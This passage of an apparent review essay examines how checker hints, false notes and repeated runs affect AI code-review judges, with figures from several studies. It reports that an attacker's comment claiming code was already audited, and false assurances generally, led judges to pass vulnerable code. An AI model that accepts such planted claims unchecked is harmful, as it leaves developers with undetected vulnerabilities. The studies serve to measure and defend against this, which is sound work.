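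One condition came close to testing narrowing. The judges received only true notes about operations unrelated to the vulnerability, so the vulnerability was left unmarked, like the cancers the mammography software missed. If the notes had drawn the judges' attention away from the vulnerability, accuracy should have fallen, but it did not change for one DeepSeek model and rose by 1 point for the other.

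This is some of the best evidence that hints don't narrow an AI judge's attention much, because it comes from real code with known defects. It has three limitations:

- The condition applied to 183 functions. The interval for the relevant notes, on about as many functions, extended six or seven points on each side, so a loss of five points could easily have gone unnoticed.
- Accuracy combines both versions of a function. If the judge missed more vulnerabilities but also raised fewer false alarms, the two changes could cancel out.
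- The judge gave one verdict per function. It may have overlooked the real vulnerability and flagged the function because of an operation in the notes, which would still count as correct.

Many systems that combine a judge with an analyser use the judge only to filter the analyser's warnings. According to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best such method was 93–94% accurate on warnings from a company's code. *ZeroFalse* (2025) reports that nine models could also reduce false alarms without discarding more of the real defects. But a judge that sees only warnings cannot report anything the analyser missed. This narrowing is intentional, but it means the judge misses every untargeted defect, so a team that uses such a filter needs another reviewer for the rest of the code.

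Test results could also serve as hints, but so far researchers have used them more to correct a judge's verdict than to inform its search. Jin and Chen built a filter for cases in which the judge rejects a program and proposes a correction. It runs both versions on the collection's tests and some additional ones, and overturns the rejection if the original passes and the correction changes nothing or makes the results worse. With this filter, GPT-4o's rejections of correct HumanEval programs dropped from 71% to 23%, while its acceptances of faulty ones rose from none to 1.8%. Most of the improvement presumably comes from the tests, and an engineer with a good set of tests can run them on the original program without consulting a judge. The filter is more interesting where the tests are incomplete, but it is also less reliable there.

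### False notes and irrelevant cues

The same researchers also gave the judges false notes to see whether they would verify them. Some notes stated that a missing check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. A careful reader could have refuted either kind from the code. The researchers compared these with true notes about the same operations.

Only the false assurances significantly reduced accuracy. They lowered DeepSeek-chat's detection rate from 75% to 64%, and four of seven models in a follow-up experiment lost 13 to 19 points. With false alarms, DeepSeek-chat cleared 79% of repaired functions, up from 67%, apparently because the alarm led it to the operation in question, where it found the check. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

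In a separate step where it only had to check each claim, DeepSeek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So in the audits it seems to have accepted assurances because it didn't check them. An assurance narrows the search very locally, by stopping it at one operation. This is a reason to be more careful with assurances than with warnings, and IBM's COBOL checker produced only warnings.

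Context that isn't about the code's behaviour can also change verdicts. *Trusting the Tool* describes earlier work in which information about a program's author, or about the outcome of a previous analysis, influenced all eight models tested. It mainly made them more or less willing to flag code in general. This affects targeted and untargeted defects alike, so it isn't narrowing, but it could easily be mistaken for narrowing in an experiment that counted only untargeted defects. In another study, with 100 samples, misleading comments had no significant effect on the strongest models.

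The researchers tried eight ways of presenting the notes to reduce this credulity. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify at first raised the detection rate with false assurances from 64% to 82%, but on new functions the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. The researchers concluded that they had overestimated the effect by choosing the best of several prompts and evaluating it on the same functions. Any comparison of prompts carries this risk, because it is easy to try many prompts.

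A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model compared each note with the code, and the judge then saw which notes the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised DeepSeek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, and didn't reduce its accuracy when the notes were true. For a second model, Qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not significant.

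The researchers also had the judge audit each function without notes, then reconsider after seeing them. Only this approach made true notes measurably useful, with a gain of 5 points (p = 0.023), but it did little against false assurances. The researchers tested it only on the functions they had used to develop their methods, so the gain may shrink on new functions, as the gain from rewording did.

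### The same prompt, run again

All these comparisons depend on how much a judge's results vary between identical runs. Tal and colleagues ran five identical scans, which allow an estimate of this variation. They sorted the findings of five Claude configurations into those that matched a reference list from a conventional analyser and those that didn't. The table shows how often each unmatched finding appeared.

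| Scans in which the finding appeared | Different findings | Total appearances | Recurrences in the other four scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| 3 | 23 | 69 | 138 |
| 4 | 12 | 48 | 144 |
| 5 | 22 | 110 | 440 |
| All | 161 | 355 | 770 |

Each of the 355 appearances could have recurred in four other scans, and 770 of these 1,420 possible recurrences occurred. A judge that reported an unmatched finding in one scan therefore had a 54% chance of reporting it again in another. For findings on the reference list, the chance was about 95% or higher, because 134 of 158 appeared in all five scans.

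The COBOL judges' retention rates of 45% to 70% are not far from this figure. IBM's checker probably didn't report most of the judges' own findings, which makes them similar to the unmatched findings here. If those findings recurred at a similar rate, ordinary variation could explain all or nearly all of the apparent loss.

The two rates aren't strictly comparable. Tal and colleagues counted unmatched findings as the same only if their type, file and line all agreed, while the COBOL experiment also accepted similar defects, a looser rule that makes a judge look more consistent. The models and tasks also differed, and one judge's repeat rate is a poor guide to another's. Claude Opus 4.6 on its medium setting had only five unmatched findings and reported each at least twice, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same setting had 60, of which 37 appeared only once.

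Verdicts about a single known defect also vary from run to run. Neef and colleagues ran each combination of model, prompt and plugin three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same outcome all three times in 95% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 75%, and the two Qwen models in 50%. Gemini was the most consistent partly because it kept missing the same vulnerabilities. Claude's detection rate was 55% in the first run, 70% in the second and 65% in the third, so a researcher who ran two prompts once each might have mistaken this variation for an effect of the wording.

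Some of Jin and Chen's results call for the same caution. They seem to have run their full prompt again when they evaluated the filter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 36% of correct HumanEval programs the first time and 46% the second, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 34% and then 25%. These differences are about as large as the entire effect of the full prompt on those two judges. For GPT-4o and Llama, the effect of the prompt was much larger than the difference between runs.

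The wording of a prompt can also affect how consistently a judge answers. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) describes an experiment in which models decided whether two pieces of code did the same thing, answering each prompt five times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consistency of the answers from Llama 3.1 and Mistral differed by more than 0.4 between prompts. The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, had little effect on most models. An aid could therefore lower a judge's retention rate by making its answers less stable, even if the judge found just as many untargeted defects on average. To detect this, an experimenter would have to run the prompt several times both with and without the hints.

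## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Anyone who uses inspection research to predict what hints will do to an AI judge is relying on an argument like this:

1. Reading aids help human reviewers find more of the defects that the aids target.
2. The same aids make those reviewers find fewer of the other defects.
3. AI judges respond to reading aids as people do.
4. So hints will help AI judges find targeted defects and make them miss others.

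The evidence about people already makes the prediction uncertain. Scenarios raised detection at Maryland and Lucent but not at Bari or Linköping, and readers using Hatton's checklist found only about half a defect more, out of 26. The strongest evidence that aids narrow attention comes from mammograms, and even there the researchers couldn't assign readers to groups at random. Even if judges behaved exactly like people, hints might neither raise detection nor narrow attention. The prediction could also come true because hints make a judge miss defects it would otherwise find, through some mechanism that people don't share.

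Whether AI judges respond to an aid as people do depends on what the aid requires and on how far the judges share human limits of attention, memory and independence.

### Asking and asserting

Reviewers read the code to answer a checklist question, but a hint already contains the answer, so a judge can copy it into a report without looking at the code. The results that Fandina and colleagues report can't show whether their judges did this.

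Copying does more damage when the tool is less precise. *SWR-Bench* (2025) describes a test with 1,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. Half contain issues that human reviewers raised and developers then fixed, and the other half have no known issues. With a simple prompt, three models found 20.4% of the issues on average and raised 1.9 false alarms per pull request. When the prompt also contained a static analyser's reports, they found 20.0% and raised 6.2 false alarms. The extra comments probably came largely from those reports, though the researchers didn't trace them. Some may have been valid, because the scoring counts every comment that matches no known issue as a false alarm.

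There may have been some narrowing even though the average stayed flat. The models' detection rate for functional issues, such as logic errors, rose from 25% to 31%. These make up about a third of all issues, so the rate for the rest must have fallen, from roughly 18% to 15%. But one model, DeepSeek-R1, accounted for most of the functional gain, and the scoring rules for functional issues differ slightly from the overall ones. It is also unclear which issues the analyser had flagged.

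An assertion can also make a judge more or less willing to flag anything. In *Recall Without Discrimination*, Rajan (2026) tested the effect of an attacker adding a comment that claims the code has already been audited. GPT-4.1 then flagged 57% of vulnerable functions, down from 74%, and also passed more of the repaired ones. Claude Opus models flagged more of both. The comment contained no information about any particular line. A list of six warnings could have a similar side effect if a judge takes it as a sign that the whole program is poor. The judge would then report more defects that the warnings don't target, along with more false alarms.

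People also copy findings they are shown, as the experiments with ChatGPT's reviews and CriticGPT suggest. For both human and machine reviewers, the important difference is whether they are given questions, as in a checklist, or findings, as in a hint. Experiments with checklists are therefore a poor guide to hints, and experiments in which people saw someone else's findings are a better one.

### How much work the aid demands

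The gains from perspective-based reading at NASA and Bosch probably came from the extra work it requires, such as writing test cases. A hint by itself requires no extra work. The guided prompt in the COBOL experiment did include an instruction to discuss the hints in detail, but that work covered only the targeted defects.

More work may not help a judge. Jin and Chen's longer prompts asked for an explanation only after the verdict, too late to improve it, and the judges rejected more correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a replication with six models, again found fewer false alarms when the prompt asked only for a verdict. If one program in ten were faulty, between 35% and 59% of the rejections with the full prompt would be wrong, depending on how one decides which programs were correct. That share is still high, but lower than the 87% implied by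 GPT-4o's results in the original study.

*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) comes closer to testing a reading procedure. It compares AI reviewers that followed prescribed reasoning steps with reviewers that reasoned freely, using what the percentages imply were 45 known bugs. With each of four ways of selecting the surrounding code, a lone reviewer found about as many bugs with the steps as without them (for example, 37% compared with 35%, and 39% compared with 40%). Lanubile and Calefato got a similar result with students at Bari. The steps made more difference after the system discarded all but each reviewer's five top-ranked comments. With one way of selecting code, three reviewers together then kept 31% of the bugs with the steps and 18% without them. So the steps seem to have helped the model more with ranking its findings than with finding bugs.

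The effect was larger in *iCodeReviewer* (2025), which describes a system with a separate, detailed prompt for each type of security problem. When the researchers replaced these prompts with single questions about whether a problem existed, the system's F1 score fell from 64% to 47%. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of reports that are correct.) The detailed prompts require more analysis, but they may also contain knowledge the model lacks, so it is hard to say which helped.

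### Fatigue and limited attention

Human reviewers get tired, which is why Fagan limited inspection meetings to two hours. An AI judge doesn't get tired between one program and the next, but there may still be a limit to how much it can handle within a single prompt.

One possible limit is the number of instructions it can follow. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) reports a test in which 20 models wrote a business report that had to include up to 500 specified words. Even the best model included only 68% of them at the maximum. According to a survey by Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, the decline took three forms:

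- Some reasoning models were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly.
- Other models declined steadily.
- The weakest lost most of their accuracy early.

Most errors were omissions, and with 150 to 200 words to include, models dropped the later ones noticeably more often than the earlier ones.

These figures are out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a May 2026 rerun in which newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words when given 5,000, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750. Arize sells monitoring tools for AI systems, but the test is easy to repeat and cost $209 in total. A checker with 30 rules is unlikely to produce enough hints to overload models like these.

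Including a word is much easier than finding a defect, though, and the results look worse when an answer has to obey every rule. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. By Kutomanov's account, almost no answer obeyed every rule once there were 80. That can happen even when a model rarely breaks any given rule. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all 80 only 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7% of the time. An engineer who gives a judge a checklist of 80 questions should still expect it to skip a few.

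The number of defects in the code seems to be a more serious problem. When a file contained nine vulnerabilities, the models in *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) typically reported three or four. One of them, Qwen2.5-32B, found 70% of the vulnerabilities in C files with one and 15% in files with nine, or 0.7 and 1.3 per file. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, in *MultiVulnBench*, call this tendency "count bias" and built a set of 20,000 files to measure it.

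The pull requests in *SWR-Bench* show a similar pattern. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with the best prompt the researchers tried. The last column is the number of issues multiplied by the detection rate.

| Known issues in the pull request | Detection rate | Issues found per pull request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.47 |
| 5 or more | 9% | at least 0.44 |

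The model found about half an issue per pull request, whether the pull request contained two issues or five. Pull requests with more issues may also be larger and harder to review, but the flat numbers in the last column suggest that the model tends to write a certain amount and stop. It averaged only 1.3 comments per pull request.

This could cause narrowing without any human-like lapse of attention. If a judge tends to stop after four findings and three of them repeat hints, it will add only one of its own. The COBOL results give little support to this idea, but an engineer can easily rule it out by telling the judge to list every defect and to leave the hints out of its count.

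### Memory

Human memory and expense limited the earlier experiments. At both Maryland and NASA, participants did not return to an old technique after learning the new one, because the new one might have influenced how they used the old. At NASA, they also could not read the same document twice, because readers have what Basili and colleagues call "non-erasable knowledge" of the defects they have already found. Each participant cost over $1,000 for two days, so the researchers could afford only a few.

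The comparison with people fails most clearly because an AI judge carries nothing over from one call to the next unless someone puts it in the prompt. This helps the engineer, who can give the judge the same program with and without hints, in either order and as many times as necessary, and compare the results program by program. Practice and fatigue, which made the NASA results harder to interpret, don't affect the judge.

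The advantage disappears if both reviews take place in one conversation. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) examines models that review a change over several rounds, with the earlier comments still in view. The models sometimes kept reporting a defect after the programmer had fixed it, because they relied on old comments or outdated code. They also dropped defects that the programmer had only partly fixed, as the review moved on to newer changes and discussions. A judge that sees its first list while it works on the second is in a similar position to the NASA developers.

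A fresh call also doesn't erase what judges learned in training. They learned from public code, which includes many of the vulnerabilities that researchers use to test them. Rajan gave seven models vulnerable Python functions and their repaired versions as separate items. Only Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were clearly better than chance at telling which functions were vulnerable, and their answers often cited the vulnerability's entry in the public catalogue or the published fix. A hint can't add much if the model already knows the answer, so an experiment on well-known code may underestimate both the gain and the loss from hints. The newly written COBOL programs avoid this problem.

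### Shared errors

A second human reviewer is valuable because two people miss different things. In Hatton's experiment, the two members of a pair seemed to work independently. People do share some blind spots, as Braz and colleagues found with security defects. But two copies of the same model have the same training, so one might expect them to share nearly all their errors.

Repeated runs differ more than that. In *SWR-Bench*, five runs of the same model had only 27 correctly identified issues in common. Some errors do tend to recur, however. In the replication of Jin and Chen's experiment, the models reviewed some programs twice, and only 28 of 167 wrong rejections became acceptances on the second review. The other 83% would remain even if a rejection required both reviews to agree.

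Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly so if the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this does to a panel of judges. Each judge had to pick the better of two responses, and the researchers calculated the average correlation ρ between the errors of any two judges. They then converted a panel of n judges into an effective number of independent ones:

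n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of judges is n when their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and falls to 1 when they always err together (ρ = 1). The table shows the results on 400 pairs of responses. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download, and the ten open-weight judges were five small models with two prompts each.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | ρ | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority vote |
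|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 open-weight judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| 6 leading models and 5 open-weight ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

A panel of three of the best models, from three companies, was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A panel's accuracy doesn't depend only on independence, since this panel's majority vote was also the most accurate. But that vote was just one percentage point more accurate than a single judge on average.

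These judges were choosing between responses, and a team reviewing code usually wants a combined list of defects. To see how much correlation would matter there, suppose that each of two judges misses a share m of the defects and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. Both will miss a given defect with probability

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If each judge misses half of the defects, two independent judges (ρ = 0) together find 75%. With a correlation of 0.56, they find only 61%. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of just 0.07 between leading and open-weight models, which would give 73%, provided the weaker model finds half of the defects on its own.

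Adding more judges can't correct an error that they all make. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for vulnerabilities in which more than 80 AI agents, including some instructed to challenge the finding, unanimously agreed that there was a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. Adding a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that both tended to make the same errors.

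A conventional checker complements an AI judge much better in this respect. IBM's checker targets what the judges missed, so it and the judges should mostly miss different defects. Putting the checker's findings in the judge's prompt loses part of this benefit, because the judge's report then depends on the checker's. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence of a defect when the judge has seen the hints.

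### Designs for AI review

These differences suggest several ways to use a checker and one or more judges. Researchers have tried some of them, mostly with models that are now old. The table shows how each change affected the share of known issues found and the false alarms.

| Change to the review | Known issues found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reviews by one model, merged (*SWR-Bench*) | 14% → 30% | 0.65 → 1.4 per pull request |
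| Three reviews by one model, merged (*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*) | 27% → 31% | rate of 83% → 88% |
| Two specialists instead of one reviewer (*SWR-Bench*) | 20% → 18% | 1.9 → 2.6 per pull request |
| A validator added after three reviewers (*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*) | 31% → 20% | rate of 88% → 75% |

The judge's and checker's lists of findings can be joined after both have finished. If the judge never sees the checker's findings, they can't narrow its search. Susan and colleagues' results for smart contracts also support keeping the judge and checker separate. But the joined list includes the false alarms from both.

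Rajan's re-examination of MultiVer shows how many false alarms this can produce. MultiVer used four AI agents and flagged a function if any of them did. The first version of the paper reported that it caught 82.7% of vulnerable functions. But it also flagged 85% of the repaired ones, and it judged both functions correctly in only 2% of the vulnerable-repaired pairs. If the agents' errors were independent, each would need to flag only 38% of repaired functions for the four together to flag 85%. A precise checker would add far fewer false alarms than another unreliable agent. The COBOL results, though, don't include a count of false alarms, so they can't show how a joined list would compare with a hinted review on that measure.

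The judge can first list defects without seeing hints from the checker. If an engineer also wants the judge to explain the checker's findings, a second call can do that after the first list is saved. *Trusting the Tool* tested this order with favourable results, but it scored only one verdict per function. The test therefore does not show whether, in a program with several defects, the second pass also finds new ones that the hints don't point to.

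Putting the hints at the end of a single prompt is not equivalent, because a model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its answer. The hints can therefore influence everything it writes, wherever they appear in the prompt. They may even have more influence at the end. In one experiment in Kutomanov's survey, repeating all the requirements at the end of a long conversation raised the share that models met by 22 percentage points.

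Identical runs of the same model produce different results, so merging them finds more issues. Merging ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash more than doubled the detection rate. Judging by the published scores, false alarms also roughly doubled, so the ratio stayed at about five for every real issue. Five Flash reviews and the merging cost $0.0037 per pull request, compared with $0.0059 for a single review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had a slightly better F1 score (20.5% compared with 19.4%). The main drawback is the time developers spend dismissing false alarms.

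In the other experiment, merging three reviews added only two bugs out of 45, which could easily be luck. The researchers also tried a validator, a further model call that checks the merged comments. It reduced false alarms but lost five of the 14 bugs the reviewers had found. A team that adds a validator to a merged list may therefore lose as many defects that way as it feared losing to narrowing.

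Giving separate judges separate duties is the Maryland design with models in place of students. An early version of *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) tested four agents that specialised in correctness, security, performance and style. On 29 samples, accuracy rose from an average of 33% for single agents to 72% for all four together. But the correctness agent alone reached 76%, so adding the other three made it slightly worse. The agents in that version also relied on fixed patterns and thresholds, which makes them more like IBM's checker than like AI judges.

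The paper's current version, *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Four models with different roles in their prompts did not measurably outperform one judge. Averaging three runs of the single judge worked better than averaging the four specialists, and cost less. The two specialists in *SWR-Bench*, which dealt with formatting and functional defects and then debated their findings, also did worse than a single reviewer with a simple prompt. The debate may have caused this, since the researchers suspect that errors spread between the agents.

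The results for *iCodeReviewer* are more encouraging, but they show that detailed prompts for each type of problem beat bare questions, not that separate specialists beat a single judge. A fair test of separate duties would give the single judge as many calls as the specialists get, because repeated calls alone can find more defects. It would also count the defects that belong to no specialist, since a team of narrow reviewers is most likely to miss these.
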